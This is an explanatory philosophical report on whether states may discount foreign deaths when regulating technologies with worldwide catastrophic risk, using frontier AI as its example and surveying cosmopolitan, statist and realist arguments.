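# May governments discount foreign lives when they regulate catastrophic technological risk?

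## The question and the terms it turns on

Governments set safety rules for nuclear reactors, chemical plants, laboratories that study dangerous viruses and other technologies that can kill people. These rules determine how much danger people face, sometimes including people abroad. When a chemical plant leaks, most of the victims usually live nearby, so a regulator who overlooks foreigners will seldom make a large error. But when a technology could kill people all over the world, almost everyone it endangers lives outside the country that regulates it.

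Suppose a government must decide how strictly to regulate a group of companies on its territory. Their technology brings jobs, tax revenue and useful services, mostly at home, but it carries a small chance of a worldwide catastrophe. Strict rules would lower that chance and also slow the gains. The government has less reason to be strict if it counts only its own people's deaths than if it counts everyone's. The question is whether it may count only its own people's deaths.

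Frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, fits this description. The companies that build these models are based in a few states, chiefly the United States and China, but a model could cause a catastrophe that kills people in any country. Most of the people at risk have no vote on how the models are regulated.

American regulators have already faced a version of this choice with climate change. To decide how strict emission limits should be, agencies estimate the damage that one ton of carbon emissions does, and they can count that damage worldwide or only at home. Presidents Obama and Biden chose the global figure and President Trump the domestic one, according to *Climate Change Cosmopolitanism*, an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. Domestic-only accounting is cost-benefit analysis that counts only effects on a state's own citizens and residents,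 while global accounting also counts effects on people abroad.

In this report, an outsider is someone who is neither a citizen nor a resident of the state making the decision. A compatriot is a fellow citizen or resident of that state, including a foreign student who lives there and a citizen who has moved away.

### Three views of what a state owes outsiders

Cosmopolitans hold that every person matters equally morally, whatever state they belong to. Statists hold that some duties of justice exist only among members of the same state, so a state owes its own people more than it owes outsiders. Political realists hold that states act, or should act, on national interest, and that moral duties to outsiders do not bind them.

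Each label covers a good deal of disagreement. In *Fifty Years of Global Justice*, the political theorist Charles Beitz (2018) describes statism and cosmopolitanism each as a family of positions that reach similar conclusions from different starting points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cosmopolitanism* (2002) distinguishes strict cosmopolitans, who think we have no stronger duty to help compatriots than foreigners, from moderate ones, who think we have a duty to help people everywhere but a stronger duty to help compatriots. A moderate cosmopolitan and a mild statist may therefore agree on most policies.

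Realists differ too, and the sources describe them somewhat differently. Beitz reports that Hans Morgenthau and George Kennan, the leading American realists after the Second World War, wanted foreign policy to serve the national interest even where morality seemed to require something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* counts Morgenthau among the classical realists, who distrust abstract moralising but accept that moral judgement has a place between states. It describes only radical realists as rejecting ethics outright. Radical realists would therefore give foreign deaths no weight at all, but other realists might not.

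Much of the debate between statists and cosmopolitans has been about whether the principles that limit inequality of wealth within a country also apply between countries. Someone can think they don't and still believe in firm limits on what a state may do to foreigners. John Rawls, whose theory of justice set off the modern debate, held both views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Distributive Justice* (2013) explains that he asked for no general levelling of wealth between well-ordered societies, only for help to societies whose circumstances keep them from having decent institutions. He also required every people to honour human rights and to go to war only in self-defence.

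### Helping people and not harming them

A duty to aid is a duty to help people whose plight one did not cause, for example by giving blood for a stranger's operation. A duty not to harm is a duty not to kill, injure or endanger others, for example by staying sober when driving near pedestrians. In common-sense morality, the duty not to harm is much more demanding. The Encyclopedia of Ethics' *Killing and letting die* (2001) observes that people who give nothing to famine relief may feel somewhat guilty but do not think of themselves as murderers.

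Some philosophers reject the common-sense view that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* recounts James Rachels's case of two men who each want a young cousin dead. Smith drowns his cousin in the bath. Jones intends to do the same, but finds his cousin already unconscious under the water and lets him drown. Jones seems no better than Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

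Warren Quinn replied that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, and that two unjustified acts can be equally bad even if one would have been easier to justify. He compared the right to keep the police out of one's home with the right to keep out ordinary citizens. The first right is easier to override, but an unjustified break-in by the police is at least as bad as one by a burglar. On this view, it takes much stronger reasons to justify killing people than to justify failing to save them. Regulators need the distinction in this form because they have to know what would justify a danger before anyone is hurt, whereas any blame comes later.

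A company that builds a hazardous technology does not mean to kill anyone and probably never will, but if it does, the lack of intent and the low probability do not make the killing a mere failure to help. *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a driver who kills someone without noticing and a poisoner who kills with small doses that had a 20% chance of not working. The victim dies in both examples. Risk imposition is broader because it covers exposing someone to a chance of harm without their consent, whether or not the harm occurs. It is harder to say when that exposure alone wrongs a person.

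### Two ways to discount a foreign life

"Discounting foreign lives" can mean that a government gives outsiders less weight when it adds up harms. The foreign-life weight, *w* for short, is how much one outsider's death counts against one compatriot's. It runs from 0, where foreign deaths count for nothing, to 1, where they count equally. If a policy would cause *H* deaths at home and *F* deaths abroad, a government that uses the weight treats the harm as

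*H* + *wF*.

At *w* = 0.5, two deaths abroad count as much as one at home. A strict cosmopolitan sets *w* at 1. A radical realist sets it at 0 and counts foreign deaths only for the harm they do to the state itself. Statists and moderate cosmopolitans may choose a value in between, though neither view alone determines which.

The phrase can also mean that the government relaxes a side constraint. The American philosopher Robert Nozick used this term for a limit on what anyone may do to people, one that is not simply weighed against the benefits of crossing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* sets out his argument. A person may accept pain at the dentist now to avoid worse pain later, because the same person gets the benefit. But a society is not a single person, so when one individual suffers for the good of others, their gain does not compensate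 that individual. Nozick concluded that nobody may sacrifice one person to benefit another, however large the total benefit.

A constraint therefore differs from a very important goal. Suppose a sheriff could save several innocent people from other killers by killing one innocent person. If the goal were to minimize killings, the sheriff should do it. *Philosophy 33*, Pomona College's course notes on Nozick, explains that under a constraint the sheriff may not kill and has no duty to stop the others from killing. Quinn's version is less absolute, since it allows strong enough reasons to override the right not to be harmed. For a government that accepts this version, relaxing the constraint would mean accepting reasons for endangering outsiders that it would reject as too weak to justify endangering its own people in the same position.

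Established rules between states seem to distinguish weights from constraints. Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, collected cases in which a state must take more care with foreigners than with its own citizens. A state may let factory fumes damage its citizens' health or property, or dam a river at the expense of citizens downstream, but it may not impose the same harms on foreigners across the border. In another case, American law capped what the operator of a civilian reactor would have to pay for an accident. Goodin argued that if a reactor in Detroit had partly melted down and spread pollution to Canada, the cap would not have limited what was due to Canadians under international law.

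No single weight below 1 produces this pattern. Goodin pointed out that if sharing a state simply magnified what people owe one another, it should magnify both kinds of duty. A state would have to help its citizens more than foreigners, which is roughly what people believe, but it would also have to be more careful about poisoning its citizens than foreigners, which is the opposite of the rule on fumes. The conventional rule for outsiders is closer to "avoid harm", meaning that they should bear none of the state's burdens and have no claim on its benefits.

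Goodin reported this rule but rejected the usual view behind it, that the state is a club for mutual benefit, because citizenship is a poor guide to who contributes and who benefits. His evidence is limited, since he used the law as a rough guide to settled moral opinion, which he conceded it matches imperfectly, and relied heavily on a 1955 edition of one treatise. Still, the cases show that people can hold both standards at once.

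A government could set *w* at 0 for benefits and still hold the constraint in full. If it could pay for a clinic at home that would save ten people or, for the same money, one abroad that would save a thousand, it would build the one at home, because it gives no weight to saving foreign lives. Now suppose the same government considers a factory near the border that would make a medicine that saves ten compatriots a year, but whose fumes would kill one person a year on the other side. It would refuse the permit, because it will not kill an outsider to benefit its own people. These decisions are consistent because the first is about what to give outsiders and the second is about what to do to them.

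The factory example also shows that a high weight cannot replace a constraint. A government that set *w* at 1 and recognised no constraint would count each foreign life in full, but it would still approve the permit because the ten lives saved outnumber the neighbour's. Weighting harms more heavily than benefits, say twenty times as heavily, would block the permit, but not if the medicine saved thirty people. Under any fixed weight, the government will go ahead if the project saves enough lives, and on Nozick's view a constraint rules that out.

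Discounting foreign lives is different from discounting future lives, and a government could do either without the other. Economists often give less weight to later effects, so that a death in fifty years counts for less than a death today. The weight given to a foreign life depends instead on the person's tie to the state, and it would apply just as much if everyone died at the same time.

### The running example

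A state has about 340 million people, roughly as many as the United States, in a world of about 8.2 billion. Companies there want to release a technology that has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing everyone. The probability is a round number chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, not an estimate of the danger from AI or any other technology. The example leaves out people not yet born and treats everyone inside the state as a compatriot and everyone abroad as an outsider, which ignores citizens who live overseas.

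Expected deaths are the number of people a catastrophe would kill multiplied by its probability. At a probability of 1 in 10,000, that is about 34,000 expected deaths at home (340 million divided by 10,000) and about 790,000 abroad (7.86 billion divided by 10,000). In this example either everyone in the world dies or no one does, so neither figure is a forecast of the actual death toll. Regulators can use expected deaths to compare a small chance of an enormous loss with smaller, more certain losses, usually after assigning a monetary value to each expected death.

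| Weight on foreign deaths (*w*) | Expected deaths as the government counts them |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 820,000 |
| 0.5 | about 430,000 |
| 0.1 | about 113,000 |
| 0 | about 34,000 |

Domestic-only accounting leaves out about 96% of the expected deaths. Because outsiders outnumber compatriots by about 23 to 1, even a heavy discount does not make their deaths negligible. Domestic deaths make up most of the weighted total only if *w* is below about 0.04. Even at *w* = 0, the state still counts 34,000 expected deaths at home, unlike in the factory case, where all the victims lived across the border.

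Each compatriot and each outsider runs the same risk, but compatriots collect most of the gains and can vote out a government that accepted the danger on their behalf. Moving *w* from 1 to 0 cuts the government's count from 820,000 to 34,000, but each outsider still faces a 1-in-10,000 chance of being killed without having agreed to it. A government that holds the constraint must justify that exposure whatever value it gives *w*, if letting the companies go ahead counts as helping to impose the risk.

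## Why a government might count its own people for more

Cosmopolitans put the burden of proof on any government that gives foreign deaths less weight. Their argument has four steps:

1. Every person has the same moral worth.
2. Nobody chooses or earns the country they are born in.
3. Something that people neither chose nor earned does not by itself justify treating them unequally.
4. So a state needs a further reason to favour its own people.

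Few writers in this debate deny that people have equal worth. *Justice Beyond Borders* (Caney 2005) uses a definition of cosmopolitanism that also requires that people matter to everyone, not only to their compatriots. A country that treated its own members as equals but ignored everyone else would not meet this requirement.

Country of birth strongly affects how rich and safe a person's life will be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *International Justice* reports that Joseph Carens compared this to feudalism, in which birth also fixed people's prospects.

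Peter Singer made a related argument about distance during the refugee crisis of 1971, when war, poverty and a cyclone had left at least nine million people from East Bengal destitute. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), he argued that anyone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning ought to wade in, even if it muddies their clothes, and that it makes no moral difference whether the person in need is a neighbour's child or a stranger ten thousand miles away. He held governments to the same standard. Britain had given the refugees £14.75 million, or about £1.60 each, when keeping them alive for a year would have cost about £52 each. Its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, was expected to reach £440 million. Singer inferred that the British government valued the aircraft some thirty times as highly as the refugees' lives.

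But budgets are a poor measure of *w*. A government may give little because it expects others to give more. Britain also had not caused the refugees' plight, so the Concorde comparison doesn't show how Britain would have weighed their deaths if its own aircraft had been likely to kill them.

Charles Beitz extended Rawls's theory to reach a cosmopolitan conclusion about wealth. Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own talents or their idea of a good life. He thought they would allow inequalities only where these made the worst-off as well off as possible. In *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), Beitz argued that the people choosing should not know their country either. He also argued that the rule about the worst-off should apply worldwide because trade and finance already tie countries together.

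Caney objects that this makes too much depend on trade. He imagines two economies, one rich and one very poor, that know of each other but have no contact. A person in one has the same needs and abilities as a person in the other and works equally hard. It is hard to see why either should be entitled to more. If birthplace is an unfair reason for having less, so is being born outside the richer trading system.

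Critics concentrate on step 3. David Miller, a political theorist who defends national loyalties, thinks arguments like this one confuse two meanings of "arbitrary". A fact about someone can be arbitrary because they are not responsible for it, or because it gives no good reason to treat them differently. A child is not responsible for being born with a heart defect, yet the defect is a good reason to operate. Being born in France may likewise be luck and still affect what the French state owes someone. Cosmopolitans can grant all this but still ask why citizenship matters, since the heart defect matters because the child needs treatment.

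Believing that people have equal worth also doesn't require treating them equally. A teacher can believe that all children matter equally and still mark only her own class's homework. Most statists take a similar view of states. *The Boundary of Justice and the Justice of Boundaries* (Tan 2006) discusses several philosophers, including Rawls and Thomas Nagel, who want equality at home but not worldwide. They all accept a duty to help people anywhere who cannot meet their basic needs, and deny only that inequality between countries is unjust in itself.

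A special reason for favouring compatriots might entitle them to a larger share of the state's wealth, or to be rescued first when the state cannot save everyone. A foreign death would count for less only if the reason justified that as well.

### Shared nationality

Miller holds that people may owe more to their compatriots simply because they are compatriots. Defenders of this view argue that much of what makes a life go well comes from belonging with particular people and sharing a culture with them, and that these personal ties carry duties. They see a nation as a tie of this kind on a large scale, which will last only if its members give its good some priority over the claims of outsiders.

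People have also felt special duties to groups other than their compatriots. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, describing the moral opinions of Victorian England, listed family, friends, neighbours and fellow-countrymen among those to whom people owe special kindness, and added that perhaps they owe more to their own race too. Singer (2004), in *Outsiders*, uses this list to argue that feeling a special duty strongly does little to prove that it exists. He proposes that a special duty is justified only if someone who favours no group could still endorse it.

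Parents' partiality toward their own children passes Singer's test. Some early Israeli kibbutzim, or socialist collectives, raised children communally and frowned on parents who showed special love for their own, but mothers crept into the nursery at night to hold their sleeping children. Singer argues that suppressing such feelings would do great harm and that children do better with loving parents. Racial partiality fails the test because it contributed to some of the worst crimes of the twentieth century and did little good.

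Shared nationality is a less clear reason for a government to count its own people for more. Its defenders can say that people who feel they belong together govern themselves more easily and are more willing to pay for one another's schools and hospitals. Goodin agreed that institutions should respect national feeling where people have it, but objected that Miller, who defends nationality, gave no reason why people ought to have that feeling or why they should not extend it to the whole world.

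Alasdair MacIntyre argued that loyalty to a particular community is a condition of being moral at all, because people learn moral rules from that community and rely on it to bring them back when they stray. He accepted that a patriot would sometimes protect the nation even when this was worse for the world as a whole, and that this made patriotism a lasting source of moral danger.

MacIntyre's argument comes closer than Miller's to supporting a discount on foreign lives, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, it depends on what the survival of a nation means. If it means that the nation's members stay alive, outsiders have an equally strong interest in staying alive. If it means that the nation's present customs continue, it is strange to count foreign lives for less in order to protect them, because customs change all the time anyway.

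Miller makes a weaker claim than MacIntyre. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nationalists of his kind do not oppose global justice as such, but they hold that nationality has some moral relevance and that the right rules for sharing wealth within a nation may be wrong for the world. This view supports fairer shares at home and perhaps some priority for compatriots in rescue, but it does not establish how much a foreign death should count.

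### Living under the same laws

The philosopher Thomas Nagel gives a reason that does not depend on culture or feeling. In *The Problem of Global Justice* (2005), he asks what justice requires among people who live under one government. These people have a "dual role" (quoted in Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being*, 2018), because the state forces its laws on them and also makes those laws in their name. Nagel argues that the state must therefore justify to each citizen the inequalities its laws produce, and that it cannot justify inequalities that rest on luck. Foreigners neither obey these laws nor have them made in their name, so they have no claim to this justification.

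Michael Blake's argument is similar but rests on coercion alone. A state threatens people with punishment, which would normally be wrong, so it owes them a justification, and giving them fair shares can be part of that justification.

Neither argument depends on whether anyone can enforce justice between countries. Tan warns against reading them that way, since people can recognise a duty that nobody enforces. For example, someone can think rich countries are obliged to give 0.7% of their GDP in development aid, as the United Nations wants, while knowing that most of them don't. Nagel holds that a demand for equal shares does not even arise between people who share no state.

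One objection is that states coerce outsiders too. A border guard who turns a migrant away uses force, or the threat of it, on someone who has no vote. Nagel's defenders reply that the guard only keeps the migrant out and does not ask her to accept the rule as her own. A. J. Julius found this perverse, because a tyrant who ruled by force and never asked for his subjects' acceptance would owe them less than a ruler who did ask. Some defenders answer that real tyrants do claim that their subjects have a duty to obey, so they would not owe less.

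Tan objects that citizens of powerful states help to impose trade rules and other international arrangements on foreigners, and so seem to owe foreigners a justification for those too. Rawls accepted that fair dealing between peoples requires some such justification, but he thought that helping societies without decent institutions was enough. Tan also doubts that a border can mark the limit of justice when people disagree about whether the border is just.

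Even if these replies fail and Nagel is right, his conclusion is narrow. Joshua Cohen and Charles Sabel, in *Extra Rempublicam Nulla Justitia?* (2006), take him to hold that there is no justice outside the state, but his view does not let states treat outsiders as they like. The justice he confines to the state governs shares of wealth and opportunity. He also accepts duties to everyone, including duties to relieve extreme suffering and protect basic rights, and a right not to be killed is surely one of the most basic.

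His reasoning may even favour foreigners where danger is concerned. If a lax safety rule leads to a fatal accident, the citizens who die at least belonged to the public in whose name the state made the rule, unlike the foreigners who die.

### Keeping a state going together

Andrea Sangiovanni bases demands for equality on what people contribute. By paying taxes and obeying the law, the members of a state maintain the courts, police and public services they all depend on. They owe one another a fair return for this, which Sangiovanni takes to mean limits on inequality. Heaney (2016), in *Revising Sangiovanni's reciprocity-based internationalism*, separates the theory's normative claim, that demands for equality grow out of this kind of reciprocity, from its empirical claim, that people stand in such a relation only inside a state. Heaney accepts the normative claim for the sake of argument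 and revises the theory to allow for demands for equality between countries.

Brian Barry gave some support for the empirical part by arguing that trade alone does not make people partners in a single enterprise. People traded pottery and weapons in prehistoric times, but nobody thinks of the Beaker Folk of ancient Europe as partners with their customers in this sense, and the spice trade did not unite East and West.

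Beitz's version of global justice, however, does not require a joint enterprise. Caney reports that Beitz applied justice to any practice that leaves people better or worse off than they would be without it, even if one side only loses. A technology that could kill people everywhere seems to burden people in this way, even in countries that buy nothing from its makers.

The theory also has trouble with people at home who cannot contribute. This was one reason Goodin rejected the cruder idea that the state is a club for mutual benefit. Foreign workers often put more into a country than they take out but still lack many of its benefits. People with severe disabilities from birth may never contribute economically, yet they are full citizens, and most people think that is right. If contribution decided whom a state should care for, the state would have to include those workers and could abandon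 those disabled citizens.

A defender can answer that reciprocity, as Rawls understood it, is a demand that citizens be able to justify their institutions to one another as free and equal people, rather than an exchange of services. This protects disabled citizens, but it also weakens the link between reciprocity and contribution. Tan suggests that a demand for justification applies among moral equals generally, so the same reply may also extend reciprocity to some foreigners.

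As it stands, the argument supports fairer shares among citizens. It could also support giving citizens some priority in rescue when they have jointly paid for the rescue service, but it doesn't apply to killing. If citizens had paid for a lifeboat, other people might have to wait for it, but the crew still could not run those people down to reach a citizen sooner.

### A division of labour between states

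Goodin instead assumed that everyone has the same general duties to everyone else, and asked how people could best carry them out. If hundreds of bathers all rush to save one drowning swimmer, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown, so the beach's managers appoint a lifeguard. The lifeguard's special duty to rescue swimmers comes entirely from a duty that everyone already had. Hospitals likewise assign each patient to a particular doctor, because patients would get worse care if every doctor split their time among all of them.

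Goodin thought that states work in much the same way. Each one looks after a particular set of people because people would be less well cared for overall if every government tried to look after all of humanity. He called this the "assigned responsibility" model. On this model, a government should put its own people first in much of what it does, although their lives are worth no more than anyone else's.

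A cosmopolitan can accept all of this argument, but can dispute parts of the arguments from nationality, coercion and reciprocity. Caney allows for it by separating fundamental principles from the rules that follow from them. Someone can count everyone equally at the fundamental level and still want people to look after particular others, if everyone does better that way.

The weakness is that people are not assigned to the states best able to protect them. Poor states have many people to protect and far less money than rich states, whose needs are smaller. A hospital that gave its sickest patients to its worst-equipped doctors would be dividing labour badly. Goodin accepted the point, but regarded it as a criticism of existing borders rather than of his model, which calls for moving resources to states that lack them or helping those states in other ways. He concluded that in the present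 world it is often, "perhaps ordinarily", wrong to give priority to compatriots.

Assigning a task to one agent can also make everyone else complacent. Goodin cited the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York, when onlookers thought stopping it was a job for the police. He therefore wanted others to have a back-up duty to act when the assigned protector fails.

Of the four arguments, this one most clearly supports a government's rescuing its own people first. It doesn't support valuing a foreign death less, because the priority comes from a duty to everyone. Goodin added that when a state injures another state's citizens, it wrongs that other state, at least on the face of it. Similarly, a lifeguard who may concentrate on the swimmers at her own beach still may not endanger those at the next.

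(It is a different thought that a government is its citizens' agent, as a lawyer is a client's, and should serve them because they chose it. That thought concerns what voters can authorise.)

### From fair shares to deaths

The arguments from nationality, coercion and reciprocity are mainly about who shares in what a state produces. If they succeed, outsiders have no claim on the state's pensions, schools or incomes. Justifying a discount on foreign deaths would require the further premise that people with a weaker claim on a state's wealth also have a weaker claim not to die from what it does.

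Everyday cases count against that premise. A driver must brake as hard for a tourist as for anyone else, even though the tourist has no claim on the country's pension scheme. According to Goodin's survey, international law also requires a state to protect foreigners on its territory up to an international standard, even if the state gives its own citizens no such protection.

In the running example, the state could collect all the tax revenue from the new technology and spend it on its own schools. Nagel and Sangiovanni would not call that unjust as long as people abroad could meet their basic needs. But the technology would still cause about 790,000 expected deaths among outsiders, and neither philosopher's argument about wealth gives the government a reason to count fewer deaths.

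Priority in rescue is closer to a weight. In *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism*, a person, A, has scarce resources to distribute between B, who has a special tie to A, and C, who has no such tie but is needier. Suppose that A is a government with one rescue ship, B is a ferry carrying ten compatriots, C is a ferry carrying fifteen foreigners, and the ship can reach only one ferry before they sink. A government that saves the ten acts as though *w* is at most two thirds, because at any higher value the fifteen would count for more.

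The same figure would also justify a government in killing outsiders to save a smaller number of its own people. Suppose that the ship can save the ten compatriots only by running down a boat with twelve outsiders on board. At two thirds each, the twelve deaths count as eight, so on this count the captain should go ahead. Many people who would rescue compatriots first would be appalled by an order to do so, because they do not apply the weight they give outsiders in a rescue to killing.

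Some governments do seem to count their own people for more when their actions endanger foreigners. Singer mentions NATO's 1999 war over Kosovo, which it fought entirely from the air. No NATO troops died in combat, but about 300 Kosovar, 209 Serb and three Chinese civilians were killed. These figures suggest that NATO accepted more danger to foreign civilians to keep its own forces safe, but they give no reason to think it was entitled to do so.

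A government that regulates private companies is like the rescuer in that it protects people from a danger the companies create, and like the captain in that the companies act with its permission. If regulation is a kind of rescue, priority for compatriots could lower the weight given to foreign deaths, but none of the four arguments settles whether it is.

These arguments also don't establish how large the priority should be. Singer allows parents only as much partiality as children need to thrive, and the same reasoning would limit partiality between compatriots to whatever makes states work well. In the running example, deaths at home make up most of the weighted total only if the government would rather save one compatriot than 23 outsiders. It is hard to see how the need for schools, courts or a sensible division of labour could justify a preference that strong.

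### Who counts as one of a state's own people

The four arguments also cover different groups of people. If a government used one of them to weight deaths, the people who got full weight would depend on which argument it chose.

| Person | Shared nationality | Same laws | Joint upkeep of the state | Assigned protector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign worker settled in the state | Outside, unless she has come to share its nationality | Inside for Blake, doubtful for Nagel | Inside | Mainly her home state |
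| Citizen settled abroad | Inside | Mostly outside | Mostly outside | Inside |
| Stateless person in a camp abroad | Usually outside | Outside | Outside | All states together |
| Citizen of a small state exposed to risks from abroad | Outside | Outside | Outside | Her own state, then others where it cannot protect her |

A foreign worker pays taxes and obeys the law but has no vote, so on Nagel's account she has only half of the dual role. Goodin's model assigns her to the country whose passport she holds, and by custom her home government protests on her behalf if the host mistreats her. She may live beside a chemical plant, next door to a citizen. If nationality or Nagel's dual role fixed the value of a life, the regulator might have to count her death for less than her neighbour's, although the same leak would kill them both. That is a good reason not to use either of them to set the value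 of a life, whatever they imply about votes or welfare.

The results largely reverse for a citizen who left thirty years ago. She still belongs to the nation, and her state still has a duty to protect her. But she lives under another country's laws and helps to pay for its services. Her own state may still have some claims on her, since Goodin notes that a state may tax its citizens abroad and even conscript them. If the weight depended on coercion or reciprocity, her death would count for less than that of a sister who stayed at home. It would count fully again if she moved back, even though her life would be no more valuable than before.

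The first three arguments usually do not cover a stateless person in a camp abroad, who has no tie of culture, law or contribution to the state making the decision. Goodin compared such people to a hospital patient whom a clerk forgot to assign to a doctor. All the doctors are responsible for that patient, and on Goodin's model every state likewise has a reason to take extra care of a stateless person. He argued that states may press their own people's claims only because everyone else supposedly has a state to do the same for them, so it is wrong for any state to press those claims strongly at the expense of people who have no protector.

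The case of the small state matters most when a technology could cause a catastrophe. An island with a competent government, good hospitals and well-run courts can protect its people from ordinary crime and disease, but it cannot set safety rules for companies on another continent. It could ban their products, which would help if the danger came from using them at home, but a ban would not protect the island from a worldwide catastrophe that started elsewhere.

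Goodin wrote mainly about refugees and states too poor to care for their people. But he also described people whose assigned protector proves unable to give "the sort of protection it was his job to provide", and that seems to fit the islanders for this one danger. Their government can look after them in every other respect, so other states may leave matters such as schooling to it. But responsibility for protecting them from the danger the companies pose passes to the states that can do something about it, above all the one where the companies are based.

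In the running example, almost all of the 7.86 billion outsiders are in a similar position. Large countries have more influence than the island because they can offer trade deals or threaten sanctions, but none of them writes the companies' rules. Each state was justified in putting its own people first on the assumption that everyone has a competent protector. That assumption is therefore least secure for the decision the regulating state has to make.

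Goodin thought bathers who want to swim without having to rescue anyone have a duty to appoint a lifeguard. He thought states that want to press only their own citizens' claims likewise have a duty to make sure everyone else has a competent protector. A state that wanted to put its own people first when regulating these companies would have to help create a body that can protect everyone else from them.

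## Political realism and the claim that states owe outsiders nothing

Statists limit equal shares to the members of one state but still accept some duties to everyone else. Political realism is often taken to go further and hold that a state owes outsiders nothing, which would set *w* at 0 and also remove any constraint on endangering them. But people use the name for three different claims:

- States do not in fact act on morality when their interests are at stake.
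- Moral duties do not bind where no common power enforces them.
- Officials have a duty to put the national interest first.

Someone can accept any of these claims and reject the others. The claim about how states behave does not make it permissible for a government to ignore foreign deaths, but the claims about enforcement and about officials might, if they are true.

### Predicting what states will do

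The American international relations scholars Kenneth Waltz and John Mearsheimer are best known for theories of how states behave. In *Man, the State, and War* (1959), Waltz argued that because no authority stands above states, it is dangerous for a state to put a larger good before its own interests. Mearsheimer similarly argues that great powers compete for power because none can be sure what the others intend.

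Beitz thinks realism became the orthodoxy among scholars because it explained international conflict better than its rivals did, and that moral argument played little part. In his view, realists say surprisingly little about whether the lack of a higher authority justifies a state in doing whatever it judges necessary to protect itself.

If Waltz and Mearsheimer are right, we should expect governments to neglect foreign deaths, but it doesn't follow that governments are entitled to do so. An economist can predict that most traders in a market will evade tax without thinking it permissible.

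Realism's prediction about how states behave would matter morally if states could not act otherwise, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. But realism holds that restraint is dangerous, not impossible, and the danger varies from case to case. In *Escepticismo moral en las relaciones internacionales*, the Spanish text of a 1986 lecture, Marshall Cohen points out that the United States did not use atomic bombs against the Soviet Union during the years when no other country had them. He takes this as a sign that moral considerations restrained the United States to some extent, although fear of a long war could also explain its restraint.

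### Hobbes and the need for assurance

The seventeenth-century English philosopher Thomas Hobbes asked what life would be like without a government. He thought that people would live in constant fear of one another, and that anyone who kept to moral rules while others broke them would become easy prey. As a real example of this condition he offered the relations between kings, who are always "in the state and posture of Gladiators", in the words that *Hobbes on the International Rule of Law* quotes. Later writers built an argument about states on this comparison:

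1. A moral duty binds a state only if it has some assurance that others will comply as well.
2. No common power enforces duties between states, so no state has this assurance.
3. So states have no binding duties to one another or to one another's people.

In *Political Theory and International Relations* (revised 1999), Beitz considers this the best argument for denying that morality applies between states, but he rejects both its premises.

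Hobbes's own view was less bleak than the conclusion suggests. The National Interest's *What Hobbes Really Said* explains that he regarded moral rules as "immutable and eternal" laws, which people can know even without a government. According to Beitz, Hobbes thought that when circumstances make it impossible to act on these laws, they still require people to wish and strive for a world where everyone could safely follow them.

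A state that accepted this would have some reason to help create the missing assurance. Hobbes did not require individuals to act first, because doing so might get them killed. Beitz points out that a state much stronger than its neighbours can often act first without undue risk, so it may have a duty to do so even if weaker states do not.

### Whether states can rely on one another

Beitz argues that comparing states to Hobbes's fearful individuals works only if four things are true. States must be the only actors that matter. They must be roughly equal in power, so that the weakest can defeat the strongest. Each must be able to run its domestic affairs independently of what the others do at home. And they must be unable to count on one another to keep rules that nobody enforces.

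Beitz thinks all four are false. International organisations and multinational companies influence what governments do, and some states are vastly more powerful than others. States also depend on one another for their prosperity and safety. Even the nuclear powers of the Cold War shared an interest in avoiding a nuclear confrontation, which he thinks justified some trust between them.

Cohen adds that states are safer than individuals would be without a government. He cites Spinoza's remark that states do not sleep, grow old or fall ill, and Hobbes's own observation that a state's people can keep working productively even under the threat of war. He also notes that many countries are on friendly terms and do not fear for their security in the way Hobbes described. Canada and the United States, for example, do not arm themselves out of fear of each other.

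These replies are weakest when applied to hostile great powers with nuclear weapons. Cohen answers that even they can distinguish weapons suited to a surprise attack from those useful only for retaliation, and that they have a strong moral obligation to build only the second kind. A realist may doubt that rivals would trust each other enough to do this.

But most outsiders do not live in a rival great power. If the United States cannot rely on China to keep an agreement, that may affect what it owes China. It is no reason to think the United States owes nothing to people in Peru or Kenya, whose governments do not threaten it.

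### What fear can excuse

The premise that duties require assurance is plausible for duties that are dangerous to keep when others do not. A state that disarms while its enemy stays armed may be conquered. Many other duties carry no such danger. Cohen argues that even without a government, someone who attacks children or people who are ill or very old is not necessarily acting in self-defence. He adds that real self-defence must use no more force than necessary and be proportionate to the threat.

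If two armed families live near each other in a country whose government has collapsed, each may reasonably refuse to disarm first. But neither can cite the other's guns to justify poisoning a well that a third, unarmed family drinks from.

A lack of assurance that other states will show restraint may excuse a state for building up its army or striking back at an attacker, but it doesn't excuse harming people who threaten no one. A government that lets companies endanger the world for the sake of jobs and tax revenue is not defending itself. It might argue that a rival would build the technology anyway and gain a dangerous lead, but that is a separate argument and would need evidence about the rival.

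Cohen observes that realists tend to stretch the right of self-preservation to cover a state's economic and ideological interests. Hobbes's argument cannot support this, because it starts from each person's fear of a violent death. Even the survival of a state is different from the survival of its people, since a state can cease to exist without anyone dying. Some American colonies and German principalities gave up their sovereignty partly to become more secure.

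A Hobbesian, as Beitz reads Hobbes, can reply that duties bind people only when keeping them serves their own long-term interests. On this view, people who pose no threat have no claim against a state that gains by harming them. Beitz objects that morality differs from self-interest because it can require people to act against their interests, so a theory that never requires this is not a moral theory.

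The reply also implies that an official has no duty to refuse a bribe that nobody would ever discover, which most realists would not accept. A realist who does accept it can hardly claim that officials have a duty to serve the nation.

### Serving the national interest

George Kennan, the American diplomat who helped shape Cold War policy toward the Soviet Union, wrote in *Morality and Foreign Policy* (1985) that government is "an agent, not a principal". He thought its primary obligation is to the society it represents, much as a lawyer's is to a client, and that it needs no moral justification for pursuing its people's security and well-being or the integrity of their political life.

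This explains why a government may put its own people's interests first. But it would justify killing outsiders only if an agent may do things for its principals that they may not do for themselves. Beitz denies this. He argues that if the people of a country have no right to enslave a tenth of their number, their leaders have no right to do it for them, and he sees no reason why actions abroad should be different.

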